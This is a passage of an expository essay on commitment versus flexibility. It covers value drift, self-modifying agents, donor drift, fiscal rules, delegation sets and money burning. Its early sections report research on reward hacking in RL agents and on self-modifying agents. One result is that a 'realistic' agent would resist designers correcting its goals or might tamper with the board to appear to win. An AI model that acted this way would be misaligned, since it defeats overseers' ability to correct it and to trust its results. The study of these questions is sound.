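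Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, restricted what an agent may learn from without restricting its actions. In one of their tasks, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but a switch changes the reward it observes for a rock from −1 to +10. Whenever the agent gets a reward it did not expect, it simulates further training with and without that experience, then scores the two resulting policies by its current estimate of what is valuable. If learning from the experience would lead to a lower score, the agent discards it.

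They tested this on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The ordinary agents hacked the reward, while the restricted agents did about as well on the true reward as agents trained directly on it. In one variant, where collecting an unexpected bonus did not interfere with the real task, the method correctly accepted every experience. An agent that stopped learning altogether after its initial training also avoided new hacks, but it did much worse than the restricted agent on the robot tasks because it gave up useful learning too.

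These results depend on initial data that contains no hacking, because without it the agent cannot tell a hack from real progress. For the robots, random movements were enough. For the grid tasks, the experimenters collected the data in a version of the task with the exploit removed, so they had to know what the exploit was. In most of the experiments, the agent also simulated the two policies using the true rules of its environment, which real agents rarely have. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience leaves the agent at most 2ε worse off than ignoring it. This limit applies to each decision separately, so many small losses could still add up.

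A designer can correct the proxy instead of restricting the agent. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) let an agent optimise the proxy, then asked for preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's. They used the answers to adjust the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for the less preferred behaviour, and repeated the process. On a set of tasks known to produce reward hacking, this method reached good performance with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

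With policies A to D and A as the reference, the first comparison would expose D, and the agent would move to C. The second would expose C, and the agent would settle on B. Between the two comparisons, the true value of the agent's policy would fall from 0 to −1, just as it does when a designer removes only D. It is therefore safer to finish the repairs before using the agent.

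## Lasting changes in values: when to bind and when to wait

Laibson's saver could protect herself from present bias with an asset that took one period to sell, because selling it brought her later selves no immediate reward. The same asset would do little against a lasting change in values. A later self that no longer cares about the original plan can start the sale, wait one period and spend the proceeds as it likes. Such a self will also want to escape a restriction for as long as it lasts, whereas someone who was only tempted may be glad of it the next day.

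To guard against value drift, the present self has to give up options for a long time, perhaps for good. This is a serious drawback because the later self learns the most over a long period, and can't use what it learns to choose an option that is gone.

### Drift against learning

Suppose the present self can either settle a matter now or leave it to the later self. With probability q the later self has drifted, and leaving it free costs L by the present self's values. Otherwise it has kept those values and learned something, and its choice is worth G more than the one the present self would have made. Binding is better when

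qL > (1 − q)G, which means q > G/(L + G).

If L is 6 and G is 2, the present self should bind once the chance of drift exceeds a quarter. If the gain from learning equals the loss from drift, the chance has to exceed a half. The saving example in the opening section involved the same kind of comparison, with an emergency in place of the new knowledge.

A later self may have both drifted and learned. It will then use its knowledge for ends that the present self doesn't share, so G counts only when there has been no drift. The size of L depends on how far the values have moved. If a donor switches from one good charity to another, for example, her earlier self may lose very little.

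### The best date to decide

Both the chance of drift and the gain from learning grow with time, so the present self can also ask how long to wait. Let a decision made now be worth 1. If the agent decides after t years and has not drifted, the decision is worth 1 + g(1 − e^(−μt)), where g is the most that learning can ever add and μ is the speed of learning. If it has drifted, the decision is worth 0. Drift arrives at a constant rate λ, so the agent still has its original values with probability e^(−λt). A plan to decide at time t is therefore worth

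V(t) = e^(−λt) · [1 + g(1 − e^(−μt))].

Waiting a little longer raises the part in brackets at a proportional rate of

gμe^(−μt) / [1 + g(1 − e^(−μt))]

and lowers the chance of still having the original values at the rate λ. The agent should wait as long as the first rate is higher. That rate starts at gμ and only falls, so waiting pays only if gμ exceeds λ. If it does, the best date is when the two rates are equal:

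t* = (1/μ) · ln[g(λ + μ) / (λ(1 + g))].

If the drift rate is 0.05 a year and μ and g are both 0.5, then gμ is 0.25, so waiting is better than binding immediately. The best time to bind is after about 2.6 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of no drift | Worth of the decision if no drift | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 2.6 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
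| 5 | 0.78 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 0.55 |

After eight years, an agent whose values had not drifted would know almost everything it could learn, yet the plan is worth no more than deciding immediately. These numbers are only illustrative, and g and μ would be hard to measure in any real case.

The assumption that a drifted self achieves nothing is also strong. If its decision is still worth k to the present self, waiting is better when gμ exceeds λ(1 − k). With k at 0.5, the agent in the example should wait at any drift rate below 0.5 a year, rather than below 0.25. If the drifted self would work against the original aims, k is negative and waiting looks worse.

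Drift doesn't cause the reversals that present bias causes. If an agent's values haven't drifted after a year and it repeats the calculation, it chooses the same date for the decision, because going a year without drifting multiplies the value of every remaining date by the same factor. An agent that also has present bias may reach that date and put the decision off again.

### Irreversible choices when values are stable

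In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, argued that the prospect of learning more is a reason to put off an irreversible choice, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher wrote about building on natural land that nobody could later restore.

Suppose a council can flood a valley to make a reservoir, which will turn out to be worth either 10 or −6, with equal chances. The council will know which by next year. Building now is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 5, because the council will then build only in the good case (0.5 × 10). It should therefore wait unless the delay would lose it more than 3. Economists call this extra 3 a quasi-option value, and it has the same source as the value of having both cocoa and lemonade in the cupboard.

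The argument assumes that next year's council will have the same values. If there is instead a probability q that it will refuse to build, whatever it learns, then waiting is worth 5(1 − q), and the present council should build now if q is above 0.6. The general condition gives the same threshold, with L = 2 and G = 3. If the danger is instead a council that will build whatever it learns, the present council loses nothing by waiting, however likely the change is, because such a council would achieve 2 on average, the same as building now. The present council therefore needs to know how its successors' values may change as well as how likely the change is.

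Binding oneself permanently is also irreversible. A law that forbids the reservoir forever gives up the value of learning, just as building it does. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's reasoning is therefore an argument against commitment devices when values are stable, but a weaker one when values are more likely to drift.

### Agents that can change their own goals

So far, drift has been something that happens to an agent, but an agent that can rewrite its own program might also change its values by choice. The ability to adopt new goals gives the agent more options, and in the opening section extra options never hurt an ideal chooser. These options are unusual because they change the values that will guide the agent's later choices.

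In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that, at every step, acts on the world and picks either the utility function or the policy it will use at the next step. The agent sums utility over time, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Its ability to change itself can be harmful or harmless, depending on how it evaluates the future.

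| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its later actions from | What it does with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either its current or its future policy | Adopts goals that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | Its current policy | Is indifferent, so may change by accident |
| Realistic | Its current goals | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

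Their example is a chess program that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent does this at once because it will then be perfectly satisfied. A realistic agent declines because it still cares about winning when it makes the choice, and it sees that a later self satisfied by any move would win fewer games. An ignorant agent wrongly expects to play just as well after the change, so it has no reason to make or avoid it.

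Everitt and colleagues prove that the option to modify itself is harmless for the realistic agent. Suppose the agent's first policy is the best one by its original goals. The agent gives every possible event some probability, so choosing a successor that would act worse after any of these events would lower the expected value. The first policy therefore chooses only successors that act equally well, and the same reasoning applies to each successor's own choice. Designers don't have to punish self-modification to get this result, so the agent can still make useful changes such as speeding up its calculations.

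Under the theorem, the agent protects its original goals whether or not they are good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its goals. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. Even if the chess program left its goals alone, it might tamper with the board so that it appeared to win, a kind of reward hacking.

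An agent's preferences can also reverse as time passes if its discount factor isn't constant. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, a reward of 16 on Tuesday is worth 8 to the agent and a reward of 30 on Wednesday is worth 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth only 15, so it takes the 16. If the agent can rewrite its goals on Monday, it can change the weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. The rewards are then still worth 8 and 10 on Tuesday, so it waits.

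This agent would depart from its present plans if it left its utility function alone, so changing the function is a commitment device. Miller and Yampolskiy add that the agent might instead bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence or resources. This is dangerous because a weakened later self may make poor decisions, and it is hard to do well if that self could face too many situations for the present self to cover with instructions.

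### Small errors in choosing a successor

Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires a perfect optimiser. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent makes small mistakes. They let utility lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so an agent can expect at most 1/(1 − γ) from any point onwards. An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice has an expected discounted value within ε of the best available.

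Suppose that by step t the agent has turned itself into something that will lose δ from then on. Seen from the first step, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ. The agent was within ε of the best at the start, so γ^(t−1) · δ can be at most ε. The expected loss from step t onwards is therefore at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the agent can achieve at most 20, and the limit on its loss grows as follows.

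| Step | Largest expected loss from then on | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 51 | 0.13 | 0.6% |
| 101 | 1.69 | 8% |
| 126 | 6.09 | 30% |
| 150 | 20 | 100% |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that performs this badly. It replaces itself at every step with a slightly different successor. With these numbers, the successors act perfectly for 149 steps and then never do anything useful again. At the first step, the agent values everything after step 149 at 20 × 0.95¹⁴⁹, or just under 0.01, so giving it up falls within the permitted error.

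The agent therefore never loses more than ε by the standards it had at the start. The result matters to a designer who cares about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. An agent with γ at 0.99 could lose everything after about 920 steps, and one with γ at 0.9 after about 70.

The limit is also only an average over circumstances. If some event at the first step has a probability of 1 in 2,000, the agent may choose a successor that will be useless from then on whenever the event occurs, because this lowers its expected value by slightly less than 0.01. (The example in the paper attaches the failure to the common event instead of the rare one, which would break the limit.)

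A perfect optimiser with wrong knowledge can lose much more at first than the imperfect optimiser, but the limits on its losses are the same at every date. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to 0.4 of the possible 20. If its probabilities for what will happen next are wrong by at most 0.01, it can lose up to about 6.4. These limits don't change because the agent chooses only successors that are perfect by its own mistaken standard, so it remains wrong to the same degree.

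Removing an agent's ability to modify itself therefore gains nothing if the agent optimises perfectly, but may preserve almost all the value if it optimises slightly imperfectly. This assumes that an agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches. Without that assumption, a fixed policy could also include a plan to stop working at step 150. Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the agent can change itself in any way at any time and nobody corrects it. They don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate like this.

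### Donors who expect to care less

Some people plan to donate throughout their careers but worry that they will lose interest. Most of the available figures come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) reported on 38 people he had met during his first year in the movement. He sorted them into two groups by how much weight altruism had in their lives, using donations of 50% and 10% of income as rough labels. Five years later, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group had stayed at about the same level. Most of the people he spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic, so they would have seen little reason to bind themselves.

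These were Savoie's own contacts. Those who fell below their original level had not always given up. He later estimated that about three-quarters of the people who left the more committed group had moved to the 10% level. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, therefore estimates that only about 2 of the 16 dropped out completely.

Todd brought together six estimates of how many people drop out, including a new one based on a weekend retreat in 2014. Of the 69 people on the attendance list, about 10 had dropped out six years later. Only one of the 24 speakers had, and none of the 14 staff. A comparison of how many people in two surveys of the whole movement said they had joined by 2014 suggested that 40% had left within four years. Todd's own estimates of how many people reduce their involvement over five years range from about 10% for the most engaged and socially integrated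 to 40% for people who had pledged to donate but took little other part. He expects the rate to fall with time, and guesses that in years five to ten it is 50–75% of the rate in the first five.

None of this measures values directly. Todd counted people who had stopped taking part and did not judge whether their reasons were good, so some may have found a better way to help. Others may care as much as before but have moved to a city where they know nobody in the movement. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift* separates these outside obstacles from changes in a person's values or motivation. One parent commented under Savoie's post that people in the movement had wrongly assumed she stopped caring about her impact when she had a baby.

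If we nevertheless treat the figures as rates of drift, we can put them into the timing example, keeping g and μ at 0.5.

| Group | Drift per year | Best time to wait | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived institutions (Trammell) | 0.005 | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Most engaged people (Todd) | 0.02 | 4.3 years | 1.32 |
| Least involved pledgers (Todd) | 0.10 | 1.4 years | 1.09 |
| Both groups together (Savoie) | 0.16 | 8 months | 1.03 |

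The rate in the first row comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who studies how philanthropists should divide their money between present and future projects. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* quotes his very tentative estimate of 0.5% a year for institutions that are meant to last a long time and have well-defined values. He based it on a cursory look at foundations from roughly the past thousand years, and it also includes the risk that somebody seizes the money. The same essay puts the rate for individuals at about 10% a year.

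The essay treats drift as one part of a discount rate δ, together with risks such as human extinction. A donor cares just as much about people in the future, but she gives less weight to future spending because it may not serve her aims. In a standard model devised by Frank Ramsey in 1928, the share of a fund to spend each year is

(rη − r + δ)/η,

where r is the interest rate and η measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If η is 1, the interest rate cancels and the share is simply δ. With drift as the only risk, an institution that drifts at 0.5% a year should spend 0.5% of its fund annually, and an individual who drifts at 10% should spend 10%.

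*Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) is an interview that covers Trammell's case for waiting much longer than a lifetime, because money can grow and later trustees will know more. Two hundred years ago, no donor could have known that bed nets prevent malaria. At 5% a year, a fund grows about 131-fold in a century. If drift is 0.5% a year, the fund has a 61% chance of still serving its founder's aims after that century, so the expected amount available for those aims is about 80 times the original. If drift is 10% a year, the expected amount shrinks every year despite the 5% growth.

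The case for waiting a century therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured well. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, a sequel to the earlier essay, concedes that we can only speculate about the risk of drift. Later trustees might also be right where the founder was wrong, in which case a fund that never drifts would keep serving the founder's mistakes.

People don't always have to choose between deciding now and trusting their future selves. Savoie recommends donor-advised funds to people who have not yet decided where to give. Money in such a fund has to go to charity, but the donor can choose the charity later. She can no longer spend it on a bigger house, but she keeps most of the benefit of learning more before she chooses. The fund does not protect her against coming to prefer charities that her present self would think worthless. Savoie applies the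 same reasoning to careers, suggesting, for example, a degree in development economics instead of general economics because it makes non-altruistic jobs harder to get. That restriction has a bigger downside than the fund's, since a student who discovers that she can do more good in another field will have fewer ways to move.

### Governments that bind their successors

A government that expects to lose power is in a similar position to a donor who expects their values to change. Its successor will control the same budget but have different priorities. Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit*, showed that a government that prefers low public spending may borrow more if it expects a successor that will spend more than if it expects to stay in office. The successor can still spend, but the debt makes spending more expensive because some of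 the taxes must go to repaying it.

To see how this works, suppose there are two periods and no interest. Each government dislikes high taxes and any gap between public spending and its own target. The conservative government's target is 28 and its successor's is 84. They measure the harm in each period by

- 3 · (spending − 28)² + taxes² for the conservative government
- (spending − 84)² + taxes² for the successor

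The successor takes the debt as given and picks the spending it likes best. The conservative government foresees this when it decides how much to borrow.

| | Spending now | Taxes now | Debt | Spending later | Taxes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives stay in office | 21 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Successor inherits no debt | 21 | 21 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Successor inherits the debt that suits the conservatives best | 24 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 48 |

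After inheriting a debt of 12, the successor would need taxes of 54 to keep spending at 42. It prefers instead to cut spending by 6 and raise taxes by 6. By the conservative government's measure, the debt reduces total harm over the two periods from 2,940 to 2,688.

The word "stubborn" in Persson and Svensson's title refers to how strongly a government insists on its spending target. In this example, the conservatives give the gap a weight of 3 and the successor gives it a weight of 1. If the conservatives also had a weight of 1, the best debt would be zero, because the higher taxes later would bother them as much as the lower spending would please them. With a weight slightly below 1, they would leave their successor some savings. So disliking public spending is not enough to make a government borrow strategically. A large debt doesn't show that a government had this motive either, since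 governments also borrow to pay for wars and get through recessions.

If the conservatives win the election, they have to repay the debt themselves. With no successor to restrain, a debt of 12 raises their total harm from 1,176 to 1,392. They lose 216 if they stay in office and gain 252 if they don't, so by the condition for binding, this debt is worthwhile only if the chance of losing office exceeds about 46%. For any chance of losing, a small enough debt is worthwhile, because a slight departure from a balanced budget does them almost no harm if they stay.

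## How much to rule out when circumstances are uncertain

The conservative government's debt discouraged its successor from spending but did not forbid it. Many restrictions are partial in this way. Members of a pension scheme, for example, must save some of their pay but can do as they like with the rest. When options come in degrees, the present self has to decide how much of the range to rule out.

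### Delegating to a biased agent who knows more

In 1977, Bengt Holmström studied the same problem with two people. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, needs a decision from an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the circumstances but has different preferences. The principal can't observe what the agent knows and doesn't pay the agent according to the decision. She can only choose which actions to allow, called the delegation set, and the agent picks one of them.

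A present self that binds its later self is like a principal delegating a decision to an agent. The later self is better informed but biased, and the options left open to it form the delegation set.

In the standard case, the right action x is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The later self observes x but has a bias b, so it takes the permitted action closest to x + b. The present self's loss is the square of the distance between that action and x. Let b be 0.3.

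If the later self is free to choose, its action is always 0.3 too high, and the loss is 0.3² = 0.090. If the present self permits only one action, the best one is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083, which is slightly better. With a cap at 0.7, the later self takes x + 0.3 when x is below 0.4 and 0.7 otherwise, and the average loss falls to 0.054.

To find the best cap c, note that the later self reaches it whenever x is above c − b. The average loss is

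L(c) = b² · (c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3,

where the first term covers the circumstances in which the later self is free and the second covers those in which it takes c. As c rises, L changes at the rate

b² − (1 − c)²,

which is zero when c = 1 − b. The loss is then b² − (4/3)b³.

A simple check also supports this result. The later self takes the same action whenever the cap binds, so that action should be right on average across those circumstances. A cap of 0.7 binds when x is between 0.4 and 1, and those values average 0.7.

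| Bias | Loss with free choice | Loss with one action | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.289 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.711 | 0.051 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

No choice beats free choice once the bias b exceeds about 0.289, the point where b² equals 1/12. But the best cap beats both at any bias between 0 and 0.5. Even a strongly biased later self takes lower actions when x is low, so its choices still carry some information that the present self can use. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap has fallen to the best single action, and the later self never wants anything lower, so it always takes that action, as it would if it had no choice.

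Freedom is more valuable when circumstances are more uncertain. Laussel and Long (2019) prove this for a constitution that limits what a politician may do, and the same holds in the standard case. If x ranges from 0 to 2 and the bias is still 0.3, the best cap is 1.7, which leaves the later self free in 70% of circumstances, compared with 40% before.

### When to leave a gap

A delegation set can have gaps. For example, the present self could cap the action at 0.7 and also forbid everything between 0.4 and 0.6. A later self that wants 0.45 then moves down to 0.4, which is closer to the right action, but one that wants 0.55 moves up to 0.6, which is farther from the right one. In the standard case these moves are equally common, so the average action stays the same, but the errors vary more and the loss rises from 0.054 to 0.0547. In general, a gap of width w adds w³/12 to the loss.

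A gap can help if the later self is much more likely to want an action just above the bottom of the gap than one just below the top, because the gap then moves more choices down than up. For a small gap, the probability density has to fall at a proportional rate of more than 1/b as the action rises. If the bias b is 0.3, that is a fall of more than about 3.3% for every increase of 0.01. The smaller the bias, the steeper the fall has to be. This is consistent with *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), which proves that a continuous range is best when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

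### Savings with two possible levels of need

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a saver with present bias who will learn something about her needs before she spends. She divides a sum y between spending c now and saving k for later. A taste shock θ, which only the later self observes, measures how much she needs money now. The two selves value the result at

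- θ · U(c) + W(k) for the present self
- θ · U(c) + β · W(k) for the later self

where U and W are the satisfaction she gets from spending and saving. The selves agree about the need but give the future different weights. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could prescribe the right amount for each level of need. Since nobody can, the present self has to choose which combinations of c and k to allow. It also can't move money from one set of circumstances to another, as insurance would.

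Suppose she has $100, U and W are logarithms, and θ is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The present self wants her to spend $33 when her need is low and $60 when it is high. With β at 0.7, a later self who could choose any amount would spend $42 when need is low and $68 when it is high. But if the menu contains only $33 and $60, the later self picks $33 when need is low, because $60 is further from the $42 it wants, and $60 when need is high. The present self therefore gets the spending it wants in both cases by removing every other option.

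This works for any β above 0.575 in the example. If the bias is stronger, a later self with a low need would take the $60, so the present self has to offer a menu with both amounts higher than it would like. At a β of 0.45, the best menu allows spending about $41 or $64.

If β is below θl/θh, where θl is the low shock and θh the high one, the best menu has only one option. Here the threshold is 1/3 and the one option is to spend $50. To see why, suppose we change the high-need option so that U rises by one unit and W falls by θl/β units. A later self with a low need finds this option exactly as attractive as before. When need is high, the present self gains θh from the extra spending and loses θl/β from the lower saving. If β is above θl/θh, this is a net gain, so the best menu has two different options. If β is below θl/θh, the present self gains from the opposite change and can keep making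 it until the two options are the same.

### When a minimum-savings rule is enough

With a continuous range of shocks, the best menu always makes the later self choose the same thing at every shock above some level. Amador and colleagues explain that a later self with shock θ chooses as the present self would with a shock of θ/β. If θ/β is a possible shock, that level of need would justify the choice. But when θ is above βθ̄, where θ̄ is the largest possible shock, θ/β is too large to occur, so no possible level of need would justify the choice. Letting the later self's choice vary with the shock in this range would only let it overspend by different amounts.

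The region in which it has no choice starts even lower, at a shock θp. Unless the rule binds at every shock, θp satisfies

θp/β = the average of θ over all shocks from θp upwards.

We found that the cap on the later self's spending should be right, on average, for the circumstances in which it binds.

If θ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 and she again has $100 and logarithmic utility, the best rule is a minimum level of saving, with free choice above it.

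| β | Minimum saving | Shock at which it starts to bind | Chance that it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 0 |
| 0.9 | $42.30 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | $44.40 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | $48.30 | 0.64 | 86% |
| 0.5 or less | $50 | 0.5 | 100% |

At a β of 0.8, the later self can't justify the spending it wants when the shock is above 1.2, but the savings minimum binds from 1.0 upward. Below 1.0, the present self accepts some overspending so that the later self can respond to its needs. A saver could impose this minimum on herself by putting $44.40 in an illiquid asset like Laibson's.

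A minimum-savings rule is fully optimal, meaning that no other menu does better, if and only if

F(θ) + θ(1 − β) · f(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards θp. Here f is the probability density of the shocks and F(θ) is the chance of a shock no larger than θ. For a smooth density, this means that a 1% rise in θ may not reduce f by more than about (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent. At a β of 0.8 the limit is 6%, and at 0.5 it is 3%. Any density that never falls satisfies the condition, as do many common ones that do. If the density falls more steeply in some part of the range, removing some amounts there would improve on the rule, for the same reason that a gap can help in the delegation problem.

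Amador and colleagues extend these results to savers who can resist temptation with effort, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. The best menu still sets a minimum level of saving, and the condition under which it needs no other restriction becomes easier to meet.

### Limits on what governments can borrow

The same mathematics applies to a government that gives public spending more weight than its citizens do, by a factor of 1/β. Here θ is the need for public services, which only the government observes. A constitution should then cap public spending, and it needs no other rule if the density meets the same condition as before. With a budget of 100, logarithmic utility, uniform shocks and a β of 0.8, the cap is 55.6, which leaves 44.4 for private consumption.

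Countries that set such limits separately may get them wrong because each country's borrowing affects the others' interest rates. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy*, Halac and Yared (2018) compare deficit limits that countries choose jointly with those each chooses alone. The joint limits are tighter if governments are only slightly biased, because lower borrowing reduces interest rates and so helps the countries that most need to borrow. They are looser if governments are strongly biased, because high interest rates discourage these governments from borrowing, and a country acting alone ignores that its own tight limit lowers rates for everyone.

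A government may also be able to break its own rules. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) assume that society can enforce rules only through penalties, which are limited in size and hurt both society and the government. They find that society should impose either no penalty or the largest one possible. Under a condition on the distribution of shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest penalty for any violation. It may be best to set the limit so that a government with a great enough need breaks it and accepts the penalty.

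### Charging for an option instead of removing it

An individual can also use a penalty in this way. In the saving and spending example, with d at 0.5, the full menu was worth 8.6 and removing the option to spend reduced its value to 8. Suppose the present self instead imposes a charge of 4 on spending, and that a drifted self in normal times would gain 3, by its own standards, from spending instead of saving. The charge deters it. In an emergency, the later self pays the charge and spends anyway, because spending is worth 15 more than saving. The present self can expect

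0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (15 − 4) = 10.2,

which is better than either of the other menus.

If the drifted self would gain 5 by spending, it pays the charge and spends. Spending in normal times is then worth 4 − 4 = 0 to the present self, and the value of the arrangement falls to

0.8 · (0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0) + 0.2 · 11 = 6.2.

| Arrangement | Value if the drifted self gains 3 by spending | Value if it gains 5 |
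|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Spending removed | 8 | 8 |
| Charge of 4 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Charge of 6 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

A charge of f is worth 11 − 0.2f if it works, because the later self pays it only in emergencies. If it fails, it is worth 8.6 − 0.6f, because the later self also pays it in half of all normal times. As with the student's fine, setting the charge slightly too low is therefore much worse than setting it slightly too high. If the present self doesn't know whether the drifted self would gain 3 or 5, a charge of 4 beats the full menu only if the chance that it works is above 60%, whereas a charge of 6 works in both cases.

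The charge does better than removal because it stops the later self from spending in normal times but not in an emergency. This works only if the later self's desire to spend is stronger in an emergency. If a drifted self would gain 20 from spending in normal times, any charge large enough to stop it would also prevent emergency spending, which is worth only 15. The present self would then have to choose between keeping the full menu and removing the option.

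Checking the circumstances is another way to allow for emergencies. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who can pay to verify what the agent knows. If verification costs little enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may take any action below the threshold. If the threshold is constraining enough, the agent can instead ask for verification and take the right action.

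Suppose a check adds 0.04 to the loss in the standard case with a bias of 0.3. The present self can set the threshold at 0.2 and allow the later self to exceed it only if a check shows that x is above 0.4. The later self then takes 0.2 whenever x is below 0.4, which adds 0.005 to the average loss. It asks for a check in the other 60% of circumstances, which adds 0.024. The total is 0.029, a little over half of the 0.054 lost under the best cap.

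### Destroying money on purpose

The present self gets nothing back from the charge of 4. Economists call such a loss money burning, even when it takes the form of wasted time or effort. The best arrangement can include such a loss because it is sometimes the least wasteful way to keep the later self from claiming an emergency when there is none.

Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that the best menu can require money burning even with only two possible shocks, contrary to what Amador and colleagues had argued. They also showed that with a continuous range of shocks, money burning can be part of the best menu at the very top of that range, where the need is greatest.

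An example with two levels of need shows how this can happen. Someone has $100, and each dollar she saves is worth 1 to her present self. A dollar she spends is worth 0.8 in normal times and 3 in an emergency, which has a probability of 0.1. With β at 0.5, her later self values saving the $100 at 50 and spending it at 80 even in normal times, so she will always spend all of it if she can.

| Menu | In normal times | In an emergency | Value to the present self |
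|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Spends $100 | Spends $100 | 102 |
| Saving only | Saves $100 | Saves $100 | 100 |
| Save $100, or spend $62.50 and lose the rest | Saves $100 | Spends $62.50 | 108.75 |

The last menu is just enough to deter spending in normal times, since 0.8 × 62.5 is 50, but it destroys $37.50 in every emergency. If the menu let her keep that money as savings, the later self would spend in normal times too. When U and W are logarithms, the present self can make an option less tempting by shifting more of the money from saving to spending, because losing the last few dollars of savings hurts so much. In this example the emergency option already has no savings, so the only way to make it less tempting is to destroy money.

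With three levels of need, money burning can be best even when savings are not exhausted. Suppose β is 0.6 and the earlier saver, with logarithmic utility and shocks of 0.5 and 1.5, can also face a shock of 0.7, though very rarely. The menu of $33 and $60 still works for the original two shocks, but a later self with the middle shock would spend $60, while the present self wants it to spend $41.

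An extra option to spend $41 would not work, because the later self would also choose it when its need is low. The best extra option is to spend $56.34, save $43.05 and burn 61 cents. A later self with the middle shock just prefers this to spending $60, while one with a low need has no reason to take it. Without money burning, the best extra option would be to spend about $57.95, so burning 61 cents adds a dollar to her savings. The middle shock has to be rare, since otherwise the present self would do better to change the options for the other two shocks. Amador and colleagues prove that money burning can be best in such cases if β is above the level at which the original two-option menu starts to work (0.575 here) and below θl/θm (0.714 here), where θm is the middle shock.

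In *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2015) apply the idea to firms. An employer may make staff complete tedious procedures before taking certain actions, even though the procedures produce nothing of value. This waste can be part of the best contract even if the employer can also vary staff pay. In the published version, they find that this waste is more likely if the employer cares more about the choice of action than the employee does.

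### A tax that makes every option worse

The charges discussed so far applied only to the option the present self wanted to discourage. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) describes a sophisticated person who would be glad to pay a tax that applies whatever she does.

A person can do a task on one of three days and gets the benefit at once. Each day, the task is worth 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.25 with probability 1/4, regardless of its value on earlier days. Her β is 1/8 and her δ is 1. Without a tax, on the second day she values waiting at 1/8 of the average benefit of 1.19, or 0.148, so she does the task even if it is worth only 0.25. She does the same on the first day for the same reason.

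Now suppose she has to pay a tax of 1/8 when she does the task, whichever day she picks.

| | No tax | Tax of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit on a good day | 1.5 | 1.375 |
| Benefit on a bad day | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Waiting on the second day looks like | 0.148 | 0.133 |
| Waiting on the first day looks like | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Does the task on a bad first or second day | Yes | No |
| Average benefit, seen in advance | 1.19 | 1.36 |

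The tax takes half the benefit of doing the task on a bad day but only a twelfth on a good day. She therefore skips bad days until the last day, and her average benefit rises even though she always pays the tax. Banning the task on bad days would raise her average further, to 1.48, but nobody else can tell which days are bad.

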